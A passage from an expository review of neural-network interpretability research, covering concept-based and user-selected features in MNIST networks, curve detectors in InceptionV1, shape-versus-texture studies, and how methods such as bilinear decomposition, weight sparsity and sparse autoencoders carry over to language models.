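Some of the concepts have no obvious name, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these don't match human intuition. They suggest that concept 1, the most common, may represent the absence of a stroke that would complete a circle. When they switched it off for a 7, the redrawn image gained a circle in its upper part and looked more like a 9. If they are right, the concept helps to rule out digits with an upper loop, much like the negative eigenvectors in bilinear networks that mark strokes a digit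 lacks.

The researchers also asked 20 people per concept to look at test images with attention maps and choose phrases that described what the images had in common, or answer "None of them".

| What participants saw | Found a description | Pairs of participants who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Parts marked by the researchers | 100% | 83.8% |
| BotCL concepts | 82.5% | 58.1% |
| Random scribbles | 12.2% | 16.3% |

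Most of the learned concepts are evidently not arbitrary blobs, but people agree on them much less often than on parts a person has marked.

In another of the paper's experiments, combinations of five known shapes determine each image's class, and ten other shapes are distractions. With 15 concepts, BotCL reached an accuracy of 99.8%, but a single concept usually covered several shapes. High accuracy and a readable attention map therefore don't guarantee that each concept is a single part. The activations can also encode more than whether a concept is present. On the datasets where the researchers tested this, pushing the activations harder towards 0 or 1 lowered accuracy, which they attribute to the loss of details such as the area a concept covers.

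The training objective also contributes to the sharing between digits. The reconstruction term rewards concepts that describe the image well, and the experiments with description length showed that strokes do this. In another version of BotCL, which reached 98.0% on MNIST, a contrastive term replaces reconstruction. It favors similar lists of concepts for images of the same digit and different lists for images of different digits. A concept absent from both images counts as agreement. If each digit had only one concept of its own, any two digits would still agree on 18 of the 20 concepts, so the term would treat them as similar. To avoid this, digits have to differ in about half of the concepts, which is possible only if most concepts appear in several digits.

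### Strokes that a person selected

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, had a person choose the features. Their MNIST network has two convolutional layers, with 10 and 20 channels (filters applied at every position), followed by an output layer. They train it in rounds, starting with the first layer. After each round, a user looks at where each channel responds in a sample of images and accepts the channels that seem meaningful. The accepted channels keep their weights from then on, and the others train again. Two penalties discourage the remaining channels from responding too much and from duplicating the accepted ones. Training moves to the next layer once the user has accepted every channel or a round yields no new ones to accept.

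The first layer learned lines in different directions. The second layer also learned more complex shapes, such as a corner found in 2, 4 and 5, and a rounded shape found in 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. When Pan and Zhang traced how the network recognises a 2, they found that the channels contributing most to its score were those for the corner at the lower left, a horizontal line at the bottom and a slanted line in the middle. This is very close to the textbook account of how a network recognises digits, and each of these pieces can also help it recognise other digits.

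The network classified 98.4% of the test images correctly, the same as an identical network with ordinary training. Using readable features therefore caused no measurable loss of accuracy here.

It is less certain that the channels detect only the strokes people see in them. Pan and Zhang also made small changes to the test images that were designed to mislead the network. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 79.1% for the readable network and 71.2% for the ordinary one. A network trained with only the penalty on activity reached 77.7%, so most of the advantage came from sparsity, although Pan and Zhang attribute it to interpretability. With changes of up to 0.3, the readable network got only 6.1% right. Channels that detect only strokes should not fail so badly unless the changes redraw the strokes. The channels probably respond to strokes in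 ordinary digits, but also to other patterns that never occur in those digits.

Both designs show that a network can classify MNIST digits from shared, mostly readable pieces with little or no loss of accuracy. But LeCun's classifier with a hundred templates per digit also did well, so we can't tell from these results whether ordinary training will find shared pieces or templates.

The extra effort these designs require is a reason for doubt. Wang and colleagues added four training terms, and Pan and Zhang used two penalties and a user who picked features. Pan and Zhang trained in repeated rounds because they expected that one round might not produce enough readable features to pick from.

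Both networks are also convolutional, so their success is weak evidence about small fully connected networks, which need a separate stroke detector for each position. The closest thing to a test of fully connected networks is the network GPT-6 Astra wrote by hand, which did much worse.

To check whether ordinary training at least keeps strokes that are already there, one could take Pan and Zhang's finished network, remove the penalties, let all the weights change again and continue training on the labels alone. The strokes in the first layer would probably survive, as they did in the pre-trained network of Erhan and colleagues. It is harder to predict whether the corners and curves in the second layer would survive.

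## Curve detectors in large image models

Pan and Zhang's readable digit network and BotCL both used convolution, which makes parts easier to learn. The best-documented parts in any image network are a family of curve detectors in another convolutional network, which was trained on photographs.

### One filter for every position

Instead of neurons with a weight for every pixel, a convolutional layer uses *filters*, small grids of weights that are often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5. The network places a filter at every position in the image and computes the same weighted sum each time. At row r and column c, a filter with weights wᵢⱼ and bias b has the activation

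a(r, c) = max(0, b + Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ x(r + i, c + j))

where i and j run over the rows and columns of the filter. The activations form a new grid, the *feature map*, and the next layer applies its own filters to the feature maps of this one.

The bar neuron in the first section stopped responding when the top bar of a 5 moved up two rows. If its weights formed a filter, the peak in the feature map would also move up two rows and keep its value.

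A 5 by 5 filter has 25 weights and a bias. It fits into an MNIST image in 24 × 24 = 576 places, and detecting the same pattern in all of them would otherwise take 576 fully connected neurons. The filter can also learn more from the same data. If a stroke is equally likely to appear in any of 100 places, a neuron tied to one place detects it in only 1% of the images that contain it, whereas a shared filter learns from all of them.

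Small filters also rule out templates in the first layer, because an MNIST digit is up to 20 pixels tall and a 5 by 5 filter can't cover all of it. The first layer of a convolutional digit network is therefore bound to contain local pieces, but they don't have to look like lines, so it is a discovery if they do. The first layer of Pan and Zhang's network did contain lines in different directions, but a person had chosen which filters to keep. Later layers cover more of the image. A second layer of 5 by 5 filters combines information from 9 by 9 pixels, or 14 by 14 if the network halves the size of the feature maps in between. A few more layers are enough to cover a whole digit, so later layers can still learn templates.

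### A family of neurons for curves

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network from 2014 that sorts the photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in one of InceptionV1's early layers that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle with some gaps. Convolution copies a filter to every position but doesn't rotate it, so the network had to learn each orientation separately.

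Because many people doubted such interpretations, the researchers, who worked at OpenAI, tested this one in several ways, starting with photographs. Photographs that strongly activated a curve neuron reliably contained a curve at the expected angle, while those that activated it moderately tended to contain flatter or slightly rotated curves. For one neuron, a researcher sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the activations, and strong activations matched the patches with curves well. Weak activations are far more common, however. When the group weighted each patch by its contribution to the neuron's average activation, clear and imperfect curves made up only 55% of the total. The group attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and some patches it had labelled as unrelated did contain faint curves.

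Photographs don't show a curve on its own, so the group also drew artificial curves with different orientations, radii and backgrounds. Each neuron responded only to curves near its own orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners did not activate it strongly. The drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation fell as that of the neuron with the next orientation rose. But the detectors are fragile, since barely visible changes in a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

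These drawn and rotated images are interventions on the input, so they show what causes the neurons to activate. So do the images the group computed, using the method of Erhan and colleagues, to activate each neuron as strongly as possible. The computed images always contained curves. Olah and colleagues say this establishes a causal link, and it does from image to neuron, but it doesn't show how much the network's final answer depends on the neuron. None of their seven arguments that the neurons detect curves involves switching the neurons off and checking which photographs the network then misclassifies.

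### From lines to curves, and a copy made by hand

The group's other arguments come from the weights. Earlier layers contain line detectors and simpler curve detectors, which feed into the full curve detectors. Where a curve of the preferred orientation would run, a full curve detector has positive weights from early detectors with a similar orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation.

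In a simplified version, a neuron detects an arch, like the top of a 0, by combining the outputs of line detectors in three places. A rising line on the left, a level line in the middle and a falling line on the right each add 1. A line on the left or right that slopes the wrong way subtracts 1.

| Drawing | Left | Middle | Right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Arch without its right third | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
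| Level line | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bowl (an arch upside down) | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Unlike the ring neuron in an earlier section, the arch neuron responds to the direction of the ink as well as its position, because the layer below has already detected that direction. Its sum is still fairly high for an incomplete arch, so it doesn't solve the problem of telling a closed loop from an open one.

Later layers use the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces, much as one would expect. Olah and colleagues also report many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

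To test whether the large weights were enough, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a curve-detecting network by hand in *Curve Circuits*. Rabiza (2026) describes the steps in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, a philosophical account of mechanistic explanation. The group first sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families and traced how each family feeds the next. Edge filters combine into short line segments, which combine into lines and early curves, and then into full curves. The group then set the weights of an empty network to follow this plan and showed the same drawn curves to this network and the trained one. The handmade neurons responded approximately like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

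Rabiza concludes that the description accurately reflects how this part of InceptionV1 is organised. The test does show that the described method is sufficient to produce responses like these. If the neglected small weights mattered much for drawn curves, the two networks should have disagreed. They may matter more for photographs, since the handmade network coped less well with colour and texture. Even so, this is a much stricter test than most of those on digit networks, where researchers usually stopped once they had interpreted a picture. (GPT-6 Astra's handwritten digit network, which did so badly, was a different kind of exercise, because Astra had no trained network to copy.)

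### Searching for the missing curves

Some orientations seemed to have no curve neuron. InceptionV1 also has "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations and partly fill these gaps. These neurons are plausible examples of superposition.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of five early layers, each with two to eight times as many features as its layer had neurons. Gorton then tested the features on drawn curves like those the OpenAI group had used. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to curves at orientations for which no neuron had been found.

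One double-curve neuron split mainly into three features, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on feature activation. As the penalty rose, the double feature's highest activation fell and the highest activations of the two single-curve features grew, which fits Gorton's suspicion. But the researcher chooses the strength of the penalty, and a similar choice changed the size of the pieces in Makhzani and Frey's digit dictionaries.

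The drawn curves make this result more convincing than those for most dictionary features, because they vary one property at a time. Gorton also looked at photographs from ten levels of activation instead of only the strongest. However, Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and gives selected examples. The paper doesn't test whether removing a curve feature changes the network's answers, or whether similar features would appear in a network with random weights.

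The original search was also too narrow. The layer with the curve detectors has several branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton had assumed that each feature would stay within one branch. A later search across all branches found that even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch with 5 by 5 filters. The features in that branch were disproportionately curve detectors, as earlier work had found. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports features that spread across layers, so a search within one layer may still miss some.

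### Curves in other networks

Olah and colleagues suggest that similar features form in different networks, an idea they call universality. They found curve detectors in four convolutional networks with different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. The same networks contain high-low frequency detectors, which the researchers had not expected. These respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Some early features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places.

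The researchers call this evidence anecdotal. Because two features can be highly correlated without being the same, they say stronger evidence would require carefully identifying several features in many networks, then showing that similar weights connect them. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would often be active on the same photographs.

The claim is also narrow, since all four networks are convolutional and learned from photographs. Anthropic's researchers looked for edges and lines in small fully connected digit networks and found none. High-low frequency detectors would be useless on MNIST, which has no blurred backgrounds. What a network learns presumably depends on what its images contain, and some direct evidence supports this. When VGG-16, another large convolutional network, learned from ImageNet photographs rotated by 22.5 or 45 degrees, it distinguished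 orientations best near those most common in the rotated photographs.

### Cars, dogs and textures

Curves are parts in the sense used for digits, because many kinds of object share them. The weights of InceptionV1 suggest that it also assembles parts into objects. One neuron in a later layer detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The network has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads, and these pathways inhibit each other until a later layer combines them. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have detected the heads from eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

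In the layer after the car neuron, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues argue that this works as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. Anthropic's researchers used the same reasoning to explain why templates for different digits could share neurons.

These circuits show that InceptionV1 has learned some spatial arrangements, but they don't show how much its answers depend on them. Around the same time, other researchers argued that ImageNet networks hardly use shape. In a 2019 experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a boat with the texture of a chair. People usually named the shape, while convolutional networks tended to name the texture.

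Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the design of this experiment favoured its conclusion. The texture often included colours and pieces of outline. It also filled the background, which gave the networks far more texture than shape to go by. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have pushed them towards shape.

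Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of making two compete. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and showed each altered image to people for a fifth of a second. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. To disrupt smaller shapes as well, they used a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photograph to grey. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

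| | 9 shuffled squares | 36 shuffled squares | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape rather than texture. The basic ResNet50 kept four fifths of its accuracy when smoothing reduced the texture in the images, but little more than a quarter when shuffling small patches disrupted local shape.

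However, those two alterations differ in strength. By the paper's measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in a photograph, while shuffling 36 squares left about 18% of the shape. The networks would probably have lost more accuracy if smoothing had removed as much texture as shuffling removed shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, which could mislead a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Comparisons within a column are safer, and they show that the same ResNet50 architecture can be much less sensitive to shuffling after better training. But Burgert and colleagues warn that some modern training methods use alterations similar to those in the test.

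The first column is the most relevant to whole shapes. When the photographs are cut into nine squares and shuffled, every network in the table keeps at least 83% of its accuracy, and people keep almost all of theirs. People can see how parts are arranged, so their result shows only that they didn't need the arrangement for these photographs. The networks' results therefore can't show whether the networks are able to use it.

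### The same pieces in two arrangements

Testing this requires images that differ only in how their parts are arranged. An earlier approach was to cut silhouettes in half, flip the lower half and rejoin the two. This fails for symmetrical shapes such as a 0 or an 8, which would look much the same afterwards. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

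A model scores a point only if it names both pictures correctly. The *configural shape score* is the share of pairs for which it does so:

CSS = (number of pairs with both pictures correct) / (number of pairs)

A model that ignored the arrangement of the pieces could give both pictures made from the same set the name of one of the two animals. It would get half of the pictures right but score zero, because a pair counts only if both pictures are named correctly. Random guessing among the nine categories gets about 1/9 × 1/9 = 1.2% of the pairs right.

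Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models and found very large differences:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, windows up to 33 pixels wide | 61.28% | 5.5% |
| Vision transformer B/16, trained on labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| DINOv2 B/14, trained on images alone | 84.1% | 61.11% |
| SigLIP B/16, trained on images and text | 74.96% | 77.78% |

The best models came close to human performance. The supervised vision transformer did poorly, but others did well. These results suggest that it is too sweeping to say that vision transformers fail to capture the arrangement of parts, an earlier finding that *Learning Object Focused Attention* (2025) repeats.

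BagNet is a convolutional network that can use only small windows of the image and can't relate distant ones to each other. Its low score on the anagrams makes it unlikely that models solve them by looking at the borders between neighbouring pieces. BagNet still classifies more than 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly, among 1,000 classes, so accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't show that a network relates distant parts of an image.

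Methods that make models favour shape over texture in Geirhos's test, such as training on images with altered textures, hardly raised the configural score. A model can do better in Geirhos's test just by getting worse at using texture, but to do well on the anagrams it has to get both arrangements right.

A vision transformer divides an image into small patches, and a mechanism called *attention* lets each patch use information from others. Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in DINOv2, one layer at a time. When each patch could use only patches up to one or two steps away, the score dropped sharply, especially if the restriction was in a middle layer. When patches could use only those further away, the score hardly changed. The supervised transformer, whose score was already low, depended less on distant patches.

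Most digit features have not had a causal test like this one. Each anagram piece is 64 pixels wide, or between four and five DINOv2 patches, so the restricted patches mostly had access to their own piece and its borders. Doshi and colleagues describe distant connections as both necessary and sufficient for the score. Sufficiency holds only for the layer they changed, because patches in the other layers could still use their neighbours.

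Doshi and colleagues also measured how similar a model's activations were for pairs of pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another model trained on images and text, pictures made from the same pieces had the most similar activations, even if they showed different animals. In the late layers, pictures of the same animal had more similar activations, and shared pieces made no difference. In ResNet50, which had a configural score of 16.67%, similarity depended mainly on shared pieces in every layer.

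That doesn't show how a model represents the whole object, although it looks like the textbook progression from parts to wholes. A model could detect a head, legs and a trunk and then check their positions, or it could match the entire picture to a flexible template of an elephant, which would also be sensitive to arrangement. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't directly examine how models compose shapes from parts.

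It doesn't examine closed outlines either. A model can tell a wolf from an elephant by the positions of the head and legs, whether or not the outline has a gap. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025), from the same group, comes closer to this question by studying how pieces of line are joined into a contour. But Doshi and colleagues note that studies of this kind typically use artificial images or train the network specially for the task. Such studies can show what a network is able to learn, but it may not learn the same thing from ordinary training.

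### Why photographs may favour parts

InceptionV1's curve detectors are much clearer than anything researchers have found in small fully connected digit networks. One obvious reason is that InceptionV1 applies the same filters across the whole image. Vision transformers also apply the same weights to every patch, so they have this advantage even though most of their layers don't use convolution. To isolate the effect of sharing weights, researchers could train a convolutional and a fully connected network to similar accuracy on the same images, then test both with drawn curves. Chirkov and Lobanov's experiment with shifted digits compared such networks, but only on accuracy.

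Objects in photographs also appear in many positions, whereas MNIST centres every digit. A template tied to one place is of little use for detecting a dog that may be anywhere in the picture. Pearce and colleagues varied position alone by shifting the training digits of their bilinear network, which then stored copies of the same pattern. A network without shared filters may have to use its neurons for such copies.

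The number of classes may matter most. Suppose each class needs 20 templates to cover its variety. Ten digits would need 200, which a modest network can hold, but 1,000 classes would need 20,000. A family of curve detectors can serve all of these classes, so each additional class makes the curves more useful without requiring new ones. Loops had the same advantage over templates when each loop came in many styles. This doesn't prove that the number of classes matters most, because ImageNet also differs from MNIST in many other ways.

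Burgert and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of the training data. They trained the same architecture, ResNet50, on ordinary photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images. The networks trained on ordinary photographs depended most on local shape, those trained on medical images more on colour, and those trained on aerial or satellite images more on texture. So the data can change which cues the same architecture uses. But the three groups of datasets differ in their images as well as their classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having many classes.

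Part of the difference may also come from how closely researchers have studied each kind of network. The OpenAI group expected to spend a week on a family of ten curve neurons but spent months. Few neurons in digit networks have received that much scrutiny, and some of their blobs might look less random if researchers tested the neurons with drawn strokes and rotated digits and rebuilt them by hand.

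A fairer comparison would keep the architecture and the method of inspection the same and change only the number of classes. One convolutional network could be trained on ten ImageNet classes and another on all 1,000, with the same number of photographs for each network, and both could then be shown the same drawn curves. If curve detectors are worthwhile because classes share them, the ten-class network should have fewer of them, or larger gaps between their orientations.

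## What carries over to language models

Text has no counterpart to a stroke such as the top bar of a 5, so the findings about digits can carry over to language models only by analogy. The methods can carry over directly because they work on weights and activations, whatever those represent, and researchers have tried several of them on text.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text before it. Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with fully connected layers. An attention layer lets each position in the text use information from earlier positions. A fully connected layer then processes each position separately. The fully connected layers are the part of a transformer most similar to the digit networks.

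### Eigenvectors need a dictionary first

Pearce and colleagues trained three transformers with bilinear layers in place of the usual fully connected ones. The smallest had 6 layers and about 33 million parameters, and learned from TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. The other two had 12 and 16 layers, with 162 and 335 million parameters, and learned from web pages.

In the digit network, the bilinear layer fed directly into the ten logits, so it was obvious what to decompose. In a transformer, a middle layer's output passes through several more layers, and nobody knows in advance which of its directions are meaningful. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the layers' outputs and decomposed the activation of each dictionary feature. This loses much of what made the method attractive for digits, because although the eigenvectors still come from the weights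 alone, the features they explain come from a dictionary learned from a set of texts, as the researchers acknowledge.

They then measured how well a few eigenvectors could reproduce a feature's activation. With a single eigenvector, the correlation between the approximation and the actual activation averaged about 0.65. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. A correlation of 0.65 means that a straight-line fit accounts for about 42% of the variation, so one eigenvector captures much of a typical feature but far from all of it. The researchers counted only texts on which the feature was active, so the figures don't show how often the approximation is high when the feature is inactive.

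The fit also depends heavily on how long the autoencoder has trained. For the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

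The reconstruction error hardly changes, while the correlation more than triples. A poor fit may therefore mean that the dictionary needs more training, not that the layer computes something complicated. This result also means that two dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well but contain quite different features.

Bilinear layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU, a common type of layer in current language models. On TinyStories, a bilinear model ended with a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for a SwiGLU model trained on the same amount of text. After the same training time, the two were practically equal.

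### What happens after "not"

Pearce and colleagues describe one circuit in detail, which they say they cherry-picked. It is in the fourth layer of the TinyStories model and reverses the sentiment of the next word. If a story has made a word like "bad" or "sad" likely, and the latest word is "not", the model should favour "good" or "safe" instead. One dictionary feature has this effect, and a second feature, which points in almost exactly the opposite direction, favours negative words after "not".

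The first feature should become active only if the text contains a negation and a negative word was likely. This is the logical operation AND, which the two-pixel network computed by multiplying its inputs. The solution is nearly the same here too, with one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. In a simplified version, let n be the strength of the negation and s the strength of the negative expectation, and suppose both contribute equally to the two eigenvectors. The feature's activation is then

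0.62 × (n + s)²/2 − 0.66 × (n − s)²/2

If n and s are both 1, this is 1.24. If only one of them is 1, it is 0.31 − 0.33 = −0.02, so the two terms almost cancel.

In the real model, the two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, and 0.76 when the activation was large. The weights make the circuit's logic unusually clear, but the researchers checked it only by comparing activations. They did not remove the eigenvectors to see which words the model then preferred. Because they selected this example, it shows that such circuits exist but not how common they are. Two eigenvectors may reproduce many other features equally well without anyone being able to interpret them.

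### Counting bits in GPT-2

Description length carries over easily, because the formula requires only the number of active features, the size of the dictionary and the precision of the values. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply it to an existing dictionary for the eighth layer of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The dictionary has 25,000 entries, of which 65 are active on an average token. At 7 bits per value, the description of one token's activations takes

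65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) = 65 × 21.6 ≈ 1,405 bits

The layer has 768 numbers per token, so sending them directly at 7 bits each takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. The dictionary appears to shorten this description by almost three quarters.

Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair, since the dictionary reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations. It may be more than slightly unfair, because a sender who is allowed to lose 7% of the variance doesn't need 7 bits for each raw number either. By a standard result in information theory, an ideal code would need at most ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1.9 bits per number, or about 1,470 bits in total. Most of the apparent saving therefore comes from the permitted error, though the dictionary may still use fewer bits, since a practical code would need somewhat more than an ideal one and the dictionary's 1,405 bits are themselves an upper bound.

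The text itself is a much shorter description of GPT-2's activations, because a receiver who already has GPT-2 can compute them from it. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so sending the text takes log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits per token. But the text doesn't explain the activations, just as the name of a digit doesn't explain how the network recognised it. Brevity is useful for choosing among dictionaries whose features people can understand one at a time, but it can't show that a dictionary is the right kind of description.

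The digit experiment compared many dictionaries at the same reconstruction error, but the GPT-2 figures come from a single dictionary, so they don't show which size of piece would give the shortest description of text.

### Training with almost no connections

The pruned digit network became readable only after it had lost most of its weights and some of its accuracy. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the number of nonzero weights in language models during training at OpenAI. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually lowered the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

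The models learned from Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks to test them, each with a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with every other node frozen at its average activation. A node is a single neuron or a single channel through which layers exchange information, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task performance in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

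The clearest circuit closes strings. In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must end with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. The first fully connected layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark and so detects quotation marks in general. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
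2. In a later attention layer, the current position looks for an earlier position where the first number is high, and copies the second number from it. The sign of the copied number determines which mark the model predicts.

Attention determines how much to copy from each earlier position by scoring the positions and applying the softmax function to the scores. If the opening mark scores 5 and nine other tokens score 0, the mark gets a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 9) ≈ 0.94. If a double mark has a value of 1 and a single mark has a value of −1, the copied number is about 0.94 or −0.94.

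Gao and colleagues tested this causally. When they froze everything outside the circuits, the models could still do the tasks, and when they removed only the circuits' nodes, performance collapsed. Few of the digit features have passed tests like these. But as noted earlier for sparse language models, further pruning can change what a node does, and that warning applies to this kind of search too. The researchers also found that some nodes in the circuit respond to other things elsewhere in the training data, so the labels are reliable for the task but not for all Python code.

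A second circuit provides even better evidence, because understanding it made it possible to predict the model's mistakes. The task is to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The model detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. If this account is right, the model should fail on long nested lists. It did, even without pruning, and ordinary models of similar ability failed too. An unmatched bracket in a comment also caused the sparse model to close a simple list with two brackets.

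The model collects evidence that usually goes with nesting instead of following the structure of the brackets. The ring neuron used the same kind of shortcut when it added up ink without checking whether the loop was closed.

Both circuits come from three tasks that the researchers chose because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of manual work. The researchers could only partly explain the computation in the third task, which involves tracking whether a variable holds text or a set.

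With the total number of parameters fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits easier to read but the models worse at predicting code. The trade-off was smaller in larger models, but the researchers could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match the most capable ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, cautions that the findings are not guaranteed to extend to more capable systems.

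One way around the extra compute that sparse models need is to connect one to an existing ordinary model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an ordinary four-layer model, and back. They then changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The results are preliminary, but unlike the work on pruned digit drawings, these experiments tested an ordinary network instead of a specially trained one.

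### Readable features that don't come back

Sparse autoencoders are the method researchers have used most on language models. Anthropic applied them to text after its digit experiments, and the features were often readable there too. In a transformer with 8 layers, features in the last layer mostly responded to single tokens, while some in the middle layers responded to descriptions of conflict or causes of death. But the researchers had been looking for features relevant to safety, so these examples are not a random sample. They also reported that, as with the digits, they had no clear evidence that they had found the "true features", or all of them.

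If a model has one definite set of features, two autoencoders trained on it that differ only in their random starting weights should find roughly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia, a model with 160 million parameters, two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each shared 42% of them. For Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters and autoencoders four times as large, the share was 30%.

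Adding more dictionaries reduces the problem slowly. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one were missing from all eight others. Some of these features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature it was matched with in another dictionary had almost nothing in common with it. A feature can have a clear meaning and still depend on the random start, which is a good reason not to assume that a clear template in a digit network would appear again from a different start.

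The share of features that recur across random starts depends on how the autoencoder is set up. Paulo and Belrose found a higher share with the older type of autoencoder, which penalises total activation, than with the type that keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched across two random starts with 512 dictionary entries, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest dictionaries also had twice as many active features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that often fewer than half of the features recur, and recommends publishing the share that do alongside the reconstruction error.

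An autoencoder can produce good reconstructions while most of its features still differ from those it would learn with more data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of data from the language model Gemma 2 and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstructions already preserved the model's predictions almost as well, but only 2% of the features strictly matched those of the 500-million-token autoencoder. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Similarly, the eigenvector fits of Pearce and colleagues kept improving long after the reconstruction error had levelled off.

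Random starts may change the individual features without changing much of what a dictionary can represent as a whole. Take four directions at right angles, (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on, and four mixtures of them:

```
½ ( 1,  1,  1,  1)
½ ( 1,  1, −1, −1)
½ ( 1, −1,  1, −1)
½ ( 1, −1, −1,  1)
```

Each mixture has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with any of the original directions it contains, so none would count as a match, even though both sets span the same four-dimensional space.

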